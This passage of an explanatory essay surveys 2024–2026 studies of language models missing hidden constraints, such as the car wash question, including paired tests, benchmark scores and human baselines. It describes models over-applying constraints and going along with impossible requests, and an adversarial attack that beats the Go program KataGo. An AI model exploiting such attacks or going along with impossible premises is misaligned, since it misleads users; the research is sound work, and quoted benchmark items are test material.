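Wunderlich ran the car wash question for Opper, a company that sells access to models and tools for improving their answers. Each of the 53 models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. In a single run, 42 chose to walk. When Wunderlich asked every model ten more times, 33 never chose to drive. Random guesses would have been right about half the time, so these models were not guessing. The short distance consistently led them to the wrong answer.

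Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while the larger and later Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. A perfect score on one question is weak evidence of common sense, because a model that merely tends to answer "drive" would also score ten out of ten. For example, Sonar, a model made by the search company Perplexity, answered "drive" in the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave much the same argument but answered "walk".

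*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a wider test that appeared in March 2026, sorted reported failures into 20 kinds of trap and included five questions for each. One kind, the implicit physical constraint, covers questions similar to the car wash question, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another covers broken devices, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered in their own words, and another model judged the answers.

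The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, was right in 80.3% of runs and answered 74.0% of the questions correctly every time. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. The physical-constraint questions were among the hardest, and the eight models averaged 40% on them. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered the famous question correctly ten times out of ten in Wunderlich's test, so success on that question did not guarantee success on the wider set.

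The more accurate model was not always the more reliable one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.3%, higher than GPT-5.4's, but it got only 58% of the questions right every time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. Someone who will ask a question only once should prefer Claude Haiku 4.5, but someone building a product that has to give every customer the same right answer might prefer GPT-5.4.

BrainBench also provides some evidence against the suggestion by Chris Hay of IBM that such errors occur mainly in small models or models with thinking switched off. Extended thinking added only about 3 percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In some categories it seemed to do harm, and Tang suggests that the extra reasoning leads models to abandon a correct first answer, but there are too few data to establish that. Tang reports ten runs per question in one place but 300 responses per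 model in another, which would mean three runs, and the published percentages fit three. With three runs, each category has only 15 responses per model, and the largest reported drop, 26.7 points, is a difference of four responses.

Every model got the same three of the hundred questions wrong in every run. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but a faulty answer key would produce the same result, and Tang did not measure how well people answer them. The examples give some reason for caution. In one question, someone whose home connection is down can often search on a phone, and in another, a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail to the dock.

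### How well people do

People don't always score nearly 100% on such tests, though test writers tend to assume they do. Tang writes that any human would answer the questions correctly in seconds, but in the only large human sample for a question of this type, 28.5% of the 10,000 people who saw the car wash question wrongly chose to walk. In Wunderlich's table, seven models did better than these people and 46 did worse.

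One explanation is that many respondents weren't paying attention. Rapidata, the company that collected the answers, showed people the question with two buttons and no context, and Wunderlich describes them as having had no time to think. But random pressing is unlikely to explain all the wrong answers, because people who press at random are right half the time, so 57% of respondents would have to have done it. Many people probably read the question quickly, noticed the short distance and gave the usual advice about short trips, which is the same mistake the models make.

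Whether models should be compared with people answering in a hurry depends on the use. A nurse at the end of a night shift may resemble the people who chose hurriedly between two buttons, but a surgeon planning an operation does not. A human baseline that mixes careful and careless people describes neither group, and critics can reasonably ask for a comparison with people who have time and a reason to get the answer right.

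A deeper problem is that people disagree about what common sense is. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used the judgements of 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Twelve of the 21 people who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. A benchmark would mark at least nine of these people wrong, whichever answer it treated as correct.

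Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't use an answer key. Their score combines how often someone sides with the majority and how often they correctly predict what the majority thinks. By this measure, 25 of 35 language models scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of the participants. Most of the models are several generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The finding about people will stay relevant longer. Participants' scores varied so much that Nguyen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to speak of a single level of human performance.

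This affects some benchmarks more than others. Many of the statements are proverbs or opinions, so it is unsurprising that people disagree about them. The answer to the car wash question follows from a physical fact, and the people who chose to walk would presumably accept a correction. But benchmarks often include questions about tact, intention and what is "most realistic", where the official answer may be only the question writer's opinion. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's answers. When the answer key is that unreliable, a difference of a few points between a model and a small group of people has no clear meaning.

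### New questions for newer models

A score can rise because models reason better or because their training data included the questions, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can happen without cheating, because a viral question and its answer soon spread across the web pages that developers use for training. Developers can also deliberately patch a known failure by adding similar questions to the training data. Contamination or patching may explain some of the rise in SimpleBench scores, since the benchmark has used the same kind of trick question for two years. Repeating the famous car wash question on the models of late 2026 would tell us even less about whether their reasoning has improved.

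Better evidence comes from questions that a model's developers could not have seen. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark, between May and July 2026. The benchmark has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that change the names, wording or layout but keep the same logic. They have published 28 families and kept 108 private. Of the 18 models in their main comparison, 16 came out after they had collected the questions.

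The best of these models, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right in 97.8% of single runs. People were right in 90.8% of their attempts at the original questions. Twelve of the 18 models scored above 90.8%, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if some model had failed it in trials, and they dropped it if fewer than three of four people solved it. Before they removed these and other unsuitable questions, people's accuracy was 80.3%. Like the models, the people worked without calculators or other tools, and they took about a minute per question.

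Some of the human errors resembled common language model errors. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Overall, though, people did best on questions about pictures and worst on arithmetic and handling symbols, while models did the reverse.

Kelly and colleagues put more weight on a stricter measure, which estimates how often a model would be right in all of 16 runs on a family, four for each version of the question. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5, which was right in 91.2% of single runs, scored only 63.0%. Nobody measured people this way. The test is also severe, since a model that erred at random in 2.2% of runs would be right in all 16 only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Asking such a model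 again, or taking a majority vote over several runs, would remove few of its errors.

The results by category help distinguish general improvement from patching. The table gives the 16-run measure for two earlier models and their successors, all of which came out after the questions were written.

| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
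| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

Training on these particular questions can hardly explain the gains, so the newer models are better at simple tasks in general. But scores improved least in "reasoning and language", the category closest to commonsense reasoning. This might be an early sign of levelling off, or it might mean nothing, because the category has only 18 families and a score of 88.9% corresponds to 16 of them. Two unusually hard or badly written families would be enough to hold every model at that score. Only four families in the whole benchmark are labelled as commonsense and physical reasoning, so a larger set of new questions of that type would be more useful than testing the old ones again.

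Errors of the car wash type still occur. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, but in 8% the model solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the testers had changed. McCoy's group described this tendency to give the probable answer in much older models. A language model assigned these labels, and a second one agreed on the cause in 84% of cases, so the shares are approximate. Such errors occurred in less than 1% of all runs, though most of the questions gave no opportunity to make them.

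The remaining weaknesses are uneven across variants of the same question. When one of the 12 best models failed anything in a family, it usually failed only one variant and solved the other three in every run. A model without the necessary ability would have failed all four. In one family about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although their developers train them separately. Kelly and colleagues had checked that question by hand and found it unambiguous. The models evidently had the ability but did not apply it to one particular arrangement of the facts. This is one of the signs of a principled failure, but most of the benchmark's errors concern images, and a partly hidden object can make one picture harder than the others without any lapse in reasoning.

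More thinking raised reliability far more on text than on images. By the 16-run measure, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematics and symbols rose from 55.1% with low effort to 97.5% with high effort, but its score on vision rose by only 3 points. Thinking helps a lot with procedures that a model can write out and check, and BrainBench suggests that it helps less when the difficulty lies in noticing an unstated fact.

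### A Go program that lost, was repaired and lost again

Repairs to Go programs have a longer record than repairs to language models. In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games without playing Go well in the ordinary sense.

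Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved, though a competent human player would have seen the danger coming. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without computer help.

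KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this sort to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The added positions protected well against the original attack, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of its games. The researchers next trained attacker and defender in alternating rounds, so that the defender faced a series of new attacks. Another newly trained attacker still won 81% of its games. Finally, they replaced the type of neural network, in case the weakness came from how the usual type processes a board piece by piece. An attacker beat the new type in 78% of games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

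This is close to a textbook case of a principled failure, because each repair fixed the cases it targeted but left related ones. The third experiment also suggests that the weakness is not specific to one network design. It may instead come from self-play training, in which the program rarely encounters such odd positions.

The analogy with language models has limits. Each attacker had played a vast number of games against its target to find a weakness, whereas a person who asks about a car wash isn't looking for one. The repairs were also narrow, while the newer language models improved on questions that nobody had targeted. If anything, Go programs seem easier to repair, because the rules are fixed and a computer can generate unlimited practice games whose results are certain. The case therefore shows that high average skill doesn't guarantee lasting repairs, and it is most relevant to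 uses where someone has a motive to make the system fail, such as fraud detection or screening legal claims.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate for ordinary use

KataGo's failure rate was close to zero against ordinary opponents and above 90% against the trained attackers. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations of games. A language model's failure rate likewise depends on which questions it is asked.

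Suppose users ask a model a million everyday questions and it gets 2,000 wrong, a failure rate of 0.2%. A tester collects 100 of those failures, adds 100 questions that other models got wrong but this one got right, and publishes the 200 as a benchmark. The model fails 50% of the benchmark, which overstates its everyday failure rate by a factor of 250, though the benchmark may still be excellent for comparing the model with its rivals or successors.

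Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks to expose weak points and that the tasks are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. They included an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. BrainBench and the car wash test also began with known failures. To estimate an everyday error rate from such scores, one would need to know how many candidate questions all the models had answered correctly and how often users ask each kind of question.

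Test scores can also overstate how reliable a model will be. Benchmark questions are short, contain everything the model needs and have one right answer. In practice, a user may leave out an important fact, mention it only in passing twenty messages earlier, or want advice on a matter where no option is plainly correct. A model could do well on every test described here and fail more often under those conditions. A hospital or a court would need to test the model on a sample from its own operational profile, the mix of cases the system handles in actual use.

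## Experiments that change one fact in a question

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may do so because the car has to be there, or because it defaults to the more cautious option. A tester can distinguish these explanations by changing the errand. Someone buying a gift card at the same car wash can leave the car at home, so a model that took the need for the car into account will now recommend walking, while a model that defaults to the cautious option will still recommend driving.

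A paired test consists of two questions of this kind that differ in one fact, which changes the right answer. BrainBench and Wunderlich's car wash test had no such pairs, so some of the correct answers on them may have come from habit.

### Selectivity

Li and colleagues turn the idea into a number. One of their pairs differs in a single word, "couch" or "lamp". A person on foot can carry a lamp but not a couch, so the change reverses the action that people prefer. Suppose the choice is between walking and driving, and a tester puts each version to three imaginary models ten times:

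| | Drives for the couch | Drives for the lamp | Accuracy on the couch question | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly attentive model | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 0.7 |
| Model that always drives | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Model that always walks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 |

Selectivity, S, is the difference between the first two columns, written as probabilities:

S = P(constrained action when the constraint applies) − P(same action when it does not)

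For the attentive model, this difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On the couch question alone, it would rank below the model that always answers "drive" regardless of the item being fetched.

A model can lose selectivity by missing a constraint that applies, as in the car wash error, or by applying one that doesn't. The attentive model misses the constraint in 10% of couch runs and over-applies it in 20% of lamp runs, so it is right in 85% of all runs. Its 90% score on the couch question alone is therefore 5 points too high. Ordinary benchmarks similarly overstate the accuracy of any model that over-applies constraints more often than it misses them. Both errors can do harm in high-stakes use. A telephone advice service that sent every caller to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would have zero selectivity because it would also send every caller who didn't need to go.

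### How distance changes the answer

Li and colleagues varied the distance to test how much the hidden constraint affects a model's answer. They used seven open models, which anyone can download and run, because researchers can see the exact probabilities these models assign to "walk" and "drive". They asked about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about a coffee shop at the same distances. Walking makes sense when the coffee shop is near, and driving when it is far. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance, so a model whose answer depended on the constraint would favour driving throughout.

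None of the seven models consistently favoured driving to the car wash regardless of distance. In each model, the preference for walking weakened with distance along a similar curve for both errands, and the need to bring the car lowered the car wash curve by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking to the coffee shop by odds of about 4,400 to 1 and walking to the car wash by about 130 to 1. It began to favour driving to the car wash at 2 kilometres and to the coffee shop at 5 kilometres. The purpose of the trip therefore affected its answer, but only as one factor weighed against distance.

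Six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car wash question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving in all six, but its curve suggests that this was because it had little preference for walking anywhere. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its odds in favour of walking were only about 2.5 to 1, so a modest push from the constraint was enough to produce the right answer. An ordinary benchmark would not show this, and GPT-OSS-120B would look like the one model that understood the question.

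The curves had similar shapes when the errand was to fill the tank at a petrol station or replace a flat tyre at a tyre shop. The tyre question is a doubtful test, since Li and colleagues themselves elsewhere list driving on a flat as something a driver can't do, and it can ruin the wheel.

These results favour the principled reading. We would expect training to create an association between short distances and advice to walk, and the errors follow that association, which has the same form in all seven models. But the models had to answer at once, without working through the problem, and Chris Hay of IBM expects such mistakes under those conditions. A model that weighs a constraint against other considerations can also be right every time if it gives the constraint enough weight. When Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not do the job, the models' curves again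 resembled each other, but five of the six models chose correctly at every price. Training might be able to increase the constraint's weight in the same way for car washes.

### Which constraints models miss

The same researchers then asked how widely the error occurs. Their Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, has 500 prompts in which a rule of thumb, such as "walk if it's near" or "take the cheaper option", may conflict with an unstated fact. They put each prompt to 14 models ten times. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but accuracy depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

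| Kind of constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot cannot carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. BrainBench had found the same weakness, which Tang attributes to models failing to use knowledge they have. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions that varied the strength of the misleading cue. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest.

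The errors cluster around one kind of fact and increase with the strength of the cue, so they are not scattered gaps. This also supports the principled reading, but the differences between models count against it. Llama 4 Scout answered 29.4% of the presence questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1%. Both are language models, so most of Llama 4 Scout's errors must come from something more specific than being a language model.

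HOB also included versions of its questions with the constraint removed. Accuracy on these was lower for 11 of the 14 models, at 73.9% on average. This suggests that some correct answers to the original questions came from habit, but the evidence is weak because the rewriting changed too much else. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers audited were close enough in wording for a clean comparison.

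### CORE-100 and the human level

CORE-100 corrects this. Each of its 100 scenarios has two versions that differ by an edit of at most two words. A language model drafted the texts, but people decided which to keep. Five raters judged every version, and no rater saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. At least four of the five had to agree on the right action, and two other people had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Li and colleagues finalized the questions before showing them to any model and registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose questions or statistics to suit the result.

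In July 2026 they put every version to ten models seven times, as a choice between two labelled options:

| | Constrained action when the constraint applies | Same action when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
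| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one and would come first in an ordinary ranking, but it chose the constrained action in 18% of the runs where nothing called for it, and it ranked fourth on selectivity.

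Errors were again concentrated in presence constraints. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 73% on these and at least 92% on every other kind. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 answered the presence questions correctly in 47% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all of theirs. Only 16 scenarios test presence constraints, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that a model will never make the error.

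The human figure comes from trained, paid raters who had no need to hurry, so it is a more demanding comparison than the 10,000 people who saw the car wash question with two buttons. It probably overstates human performance somewhat, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters agreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.009 is far too small to be meaningful, because its true selectivity could be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.92. The ranges for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the human figure.

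DeepSeek V4 Pro, which learns by predicting text, matched attentive people on both halves of a paired test. Hidden constraints are therefore not beyond every system that learns this way. The other models' shortfall must have a narrower cause, perhaps their size, data or later training, which developers can change. This one result matters more to the dispute than the average of all ten models, and it is the strongest evidence in these experiments for the incidental reading. The experiments included none of the models that led SimpleBench by September 2026, so the best current result may be higher.

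A critic can reply that the test is easy in one respect, because it offers the model the right action as one of two options, whereas a user who wants advice may not mention that action. CORE-100 also provides little evidence about high-stakes use. Li and colleagues left out several medical scenarios because the right answer was open to dispute. One involved an urgent-care clinic and a fracture, and many such clinics do treat simple fractures. Excluding disputed cases keeps the experiment clean, but clinics still have to deal with them.

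### Impossible tasks surrounded by numbers

DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on questions that offered no answer options. SaliTrap, the benchmark in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, has 1,145 impossible requests, each written as a planning problem full of figures. In one, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres using an open funnel. The model is given the worker's pace, the load per trip and the charge per trip, and is asked for the number of trips and their total cost. It should point out that the sand would run out of the funnel, without calculating either number.

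Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. Eight models avoided it in less than 30% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 14.4%. At first sight, these results fit the principled reading's prediction that a model can do well in one setting and fail badly in a new one.

SaliTrap's scores are hard to interpret. The researchers tested each draft question on one of four strong models and kept it if the model failed. Otherwise, they had another model disguise the trap better. Like other benchmarks built from failures, SaliTrap therefore doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers also didn't measure how many people would fall for the same questions. And because every request is impossible, a model that objected to everything could score 100%.

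In many of the failures, the model did notice the problem. The model GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1% of cases, and in another 44.0% it recognised the problem early but did the calculation anyway. SaliTrap reasonably counts these replies as failures, but a user who reads that a funnel can't hold sand is better off than one who receives only a schedule.

The researchers took such replies from four models and asked again in three ways. They added a hint that the task might be impossible, said that the question contained an impossible premise, or dropped the story and asked only whether the statement was feasible. With the last two methods, every model correctly rejected the premise in more than 90% of cases. The hint worked about as well for three of the models, but with it Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the premise in only 60.1% of cases.

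The researchers conclude from this that the models have the knowledge and that the misleading task suppresses it. That is convincing for these cases, though unsurprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem once. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on replies that never raised an objection, where the knowledge might really be missing. The result is consistent with either a principled failure or one that developers can fix. If a model repeatedly fails to use knowledge it has across settings, that is a sign of a principled failure, but a tendency to go along with the user's request may come from post-training, which developers can revise.

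### Prompts that seem to repair the error

If a model has the relevant knowledge, the right instruction might get it to use that knowledge. GLM-5.1's score on SaliTrap rose from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%, when the prompt told them to check first whether the job could be done with the given tools and conditions. Two other instructions produced gains of 18 to 22 percentage points.

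Jo's experiments on the car wash question suggest how such instructions work. The instruction that worked made Claude Sonnet 4.5 write under the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result. The model described a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and a task about the person in the three wrong ones. Once it had written that the car needed to get there, it advised driving. Even without instructions, it corrected itself in 95% of trials when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, although that question nearly reveals the answer.

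The repair never failed when Jo used it alone on a newer Claude model, but it mostly failed inside the 60-line prompt of a real product, an interview-coaching program. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model more likely to answer before it reasons. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the headings, and ended by telling the user to drive.

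That explanation is probably incomplete. With one of the two user profiles that Jo tried, all 20 replies were wrong and none mentioned that the car had to be there, so correct reasoning that came too late does not explain those errors. The product's prompt also asked for most answers to be 30 to 60 words long, which leaves little room for reasoning. Jo did not try removing either instruction. Whatever the cause, a score measured with a short prompt may not carry over to the longer prompt that customers will use.

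Neither of Jo's studies included a control such as the gift card errand, so a perfect score might partly reflect a stronger tendency to recommend driving. Li and colleagues checked for this when they tested three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the 12 combinations, only telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal reliably raised selectivity on CORE-100, by 0.041.

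On HOB, instructing GPT-5.4 to list the conditions raised the share of all 500 prompts that it got right in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.044, because the model applied absent constraints more often and noticed real ones barely more often. The gain on HOB may still be real, since the two benchmarks differ in wording, answer format and marking. But the HOB gain was clearly misleading for Llama 4 Scout, whose overall score rose by 6.6 points while its score on questions with a hidden constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

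An instruction can also seriously worsen a model's reasoning in a way that ordinary scoring would not reveal. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, it accounted for real constraints as often as before, but it applied constraints that were not present far more often. Its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

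Grading can distort the results in the same direction. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When they told it which constraint the scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the constraint-free versions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the right answer and the reply, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings. This casts doubt on one result from a study that used a single language model as grader. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reported that instructions like these made over-application much worse. On CORE-100, where a simple program read off the chosen option, most of that harm disappeared.

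Overall, the prompting studies fit the prediction that repairs to a principled failure will fix the cases they target but not related ones. They provide much less evidence about repairs made through training. With the four headings alone, the newer Claude model did better than the older one, and models differed widely on CORE-100 without any special instructions.

### Adding a detail that should change nothing

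A reliable adviser has to respond to the facts that matter and ignore the rest. Paired tests measure how well a model does the first. An experimenter can test the second by adding an irrelevant passage to the question and checking whether the answer stays the same.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an added passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution. The passage was typically 37 words long. Each problem had one verifiable answer, and Akimitsu kept the problems private so that no model could have trained on them. The models answered each version five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without one, producing 45,402 scored responses.

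The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7% to about 46%. It made 37 of the 38 models less accurate, one by 27.3 points, and the other model improved by 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the passage's effect. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points for models that reason by default and by 13.9 points for models with no reasoning mode, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

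The damage would be hard for a supervisor to spot. With the passage present, models still explained their answers, and the answers followed from the explanations 85% of the time, compared with 86% without it. Their accuracy also fell most on the quarter of problems they had rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on the quarter they had rated hardest. Part of that difference arises because a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model rarely solved, the difference shrank and might have been due to chance.

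The effect appeared in nearly every model, and reasoning gave no detectable protection against it. This suggests a common cause, which favours the principled reading. But the experiment had no human comparison group. Examiners add irrelevant details to problems because they distract students too, so it is unclear whether a loss of 12 points is unusual. The problems are also very different from everyday reasoning, so the experiment tests the same weakness in a different kind of task.

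Not every irrelevant detail distracts models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on chains of four logical steps with irrelevant rules added. Most of the models remained stable with 32 such rules, and two small ones still answered every question correctly with 128, but the accuracy of a small version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64. An unused rule in a logic puzzle is easy to ignore because it leads nowhere, whereas Akimitsu's passages seemed to belong to the problem. How relevant a detail seems appears to matter more than how many details there are, which agrees with the results on distance. This makes failures hard to predict, because no one has a general way to measure how relevant a detail will seem to a model.

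### Looking inside two models

The experiments so far record which facts change a model's answer. Models that compute answers in very different ways could still behave alike, so these results describe only behaviour. When Li and colleagues say that a constraint shifts a decision, they are describing the pattern of answers and make no claim about the process that produces it.

Li, Krishnan and Padman examined the internal states of two open models, meaning the numbers each model computes as it processes a question. They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal state whether a question had an unstated constraint. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Next they ran a version of the question that stated the constraint, copied part of the model's internal state, and inserted it while the model processed the version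 that left the constraint unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on average, and it had little effect on questions without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect.

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models register the constraint but do not reliably use it in the decision. The probe is their weaker evidence, because they collected their data in May 2026, using questions based on HOB, before the closely matched pairs existed. If the two versions of a question differed in length or phrasing, the probe could have detected that difference instead of the constraint. The transplant is better evidence because it selectively changed the answers in Qwen3-14B. It failed in GPT-OSS-20B, but perhaps only because the researchers changed a single layer, which may have been the wrong one. If the two models really do differ, the same error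 has more than one internal cause, and a repair that works for one model may not work for another.

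## Whether failures can be predicted in advance

The case against deployment assumes that nobody can guard against unexpected failures. A failure can be unexpected in three senses. The user may not foresee it, the model's confidence may give no sign of it, or no outside method may be able to forecast it. If a failure surprises only the user, the system can hand the case to someone else when the model's confidence is low. If the model's confidence gives no warning either, a separate program that has learned where the model tends to fail can block the question. Only a failure that gets past both safeguards is unpredictable in the sense the argument requires.

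### What people can foresee

People have some idea of which tasks a model will fail, if only because they know which ones they would find hard themselves. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how well human expectations of difficulty predict models' failures. They gave 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rearranging a conference timetable. Each task came in 15 natural wordings. Participants estimated how likely people were to fail sample questions, and the researchers used these estimates to rate the difficulty of every question from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" into "acknowledgements"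 scored 97.

The models failed more often on questions that people expected to be hard, so intuition about difficulty has some value. But users could count on a right answer in almost no range of easy questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family answered even the simplest questions correctly 60% of the time. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though it answered science questions almost perfectly up to the medium level.

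Greater ability can make failures harder to foresee. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people had reason to trust them with short sums and were surprised when a model failed at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeded at "3913 + 92 =". Later models also gave users less warning. Early ones often refused to answer or produced something that was plainly not an answer, whereas later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers and did not decline more often as the questions became harder.

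In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult, except for easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are quick to check. Most participants were not experts, so a doctor who reviews medical advice might do better. The models were also old and neither used tools nor reasoned at length, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The result about supervision is less dated, because it depends on how easily people can check an answer as well as on how often the model is wrong.

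Users also judge a model by experience, assuming that a request that worked yesterday will work today in slightly different words. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested this assumption on 46 models. They started with 541 instructions whose results a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. For each instruction, they produced nine variants: three that reword it, three that add a compatible requirement, and three that change a detail, such as the word count. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 instructions for which a model succeeds on all ten versions.

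GPT-5 was the most reliable model. It followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but its reliable@10 was 78.4%. It therefore failed at least one related instruction for nearly one in five of the originals it had followed. A version of GPT-3.5, an older model, scored 61.6% and 27.9% on the same two measures.

Some of this fall would occur even if failures were random. A model that failed at random 4.1% of the time would get all ten versions right only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated on certain instructions. Reliable@10 still adds information to plain accuracy, because it ranks models differently. Gemma-3-27B came 17th among the 26 open models on the original instructions and 7th on reliable@10. The test covers word counts and formats, not common sense, but a user can hardly guess which small change of wording will cause a failure.

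### What a model's confidence reveals

A failure that the user does not foresee may do little harm if the model reports low confidence. A system can then use selective prediction, answering only when the model's confidence passes a threshold and handing over the other cases. How well this works depends on the calibration and discrimination of the confidence scores. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

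Suppose that a clinic puts 1,000 cases to each of three imaginary models, and that each model is right in 900 of them. Their confidence scores differ:

| | Cases with higher confidence | Cases with lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Informative model | 800 at 98%, of which 16 wrong | 200 at 58%, of which 84 wrong |
| Flat model | 1,000 at 90%, of which 100 wrong | None |
| Overconfident model | 800 at 99%, of which 16 wrong | 200 at 95%, of which 84 wrong |

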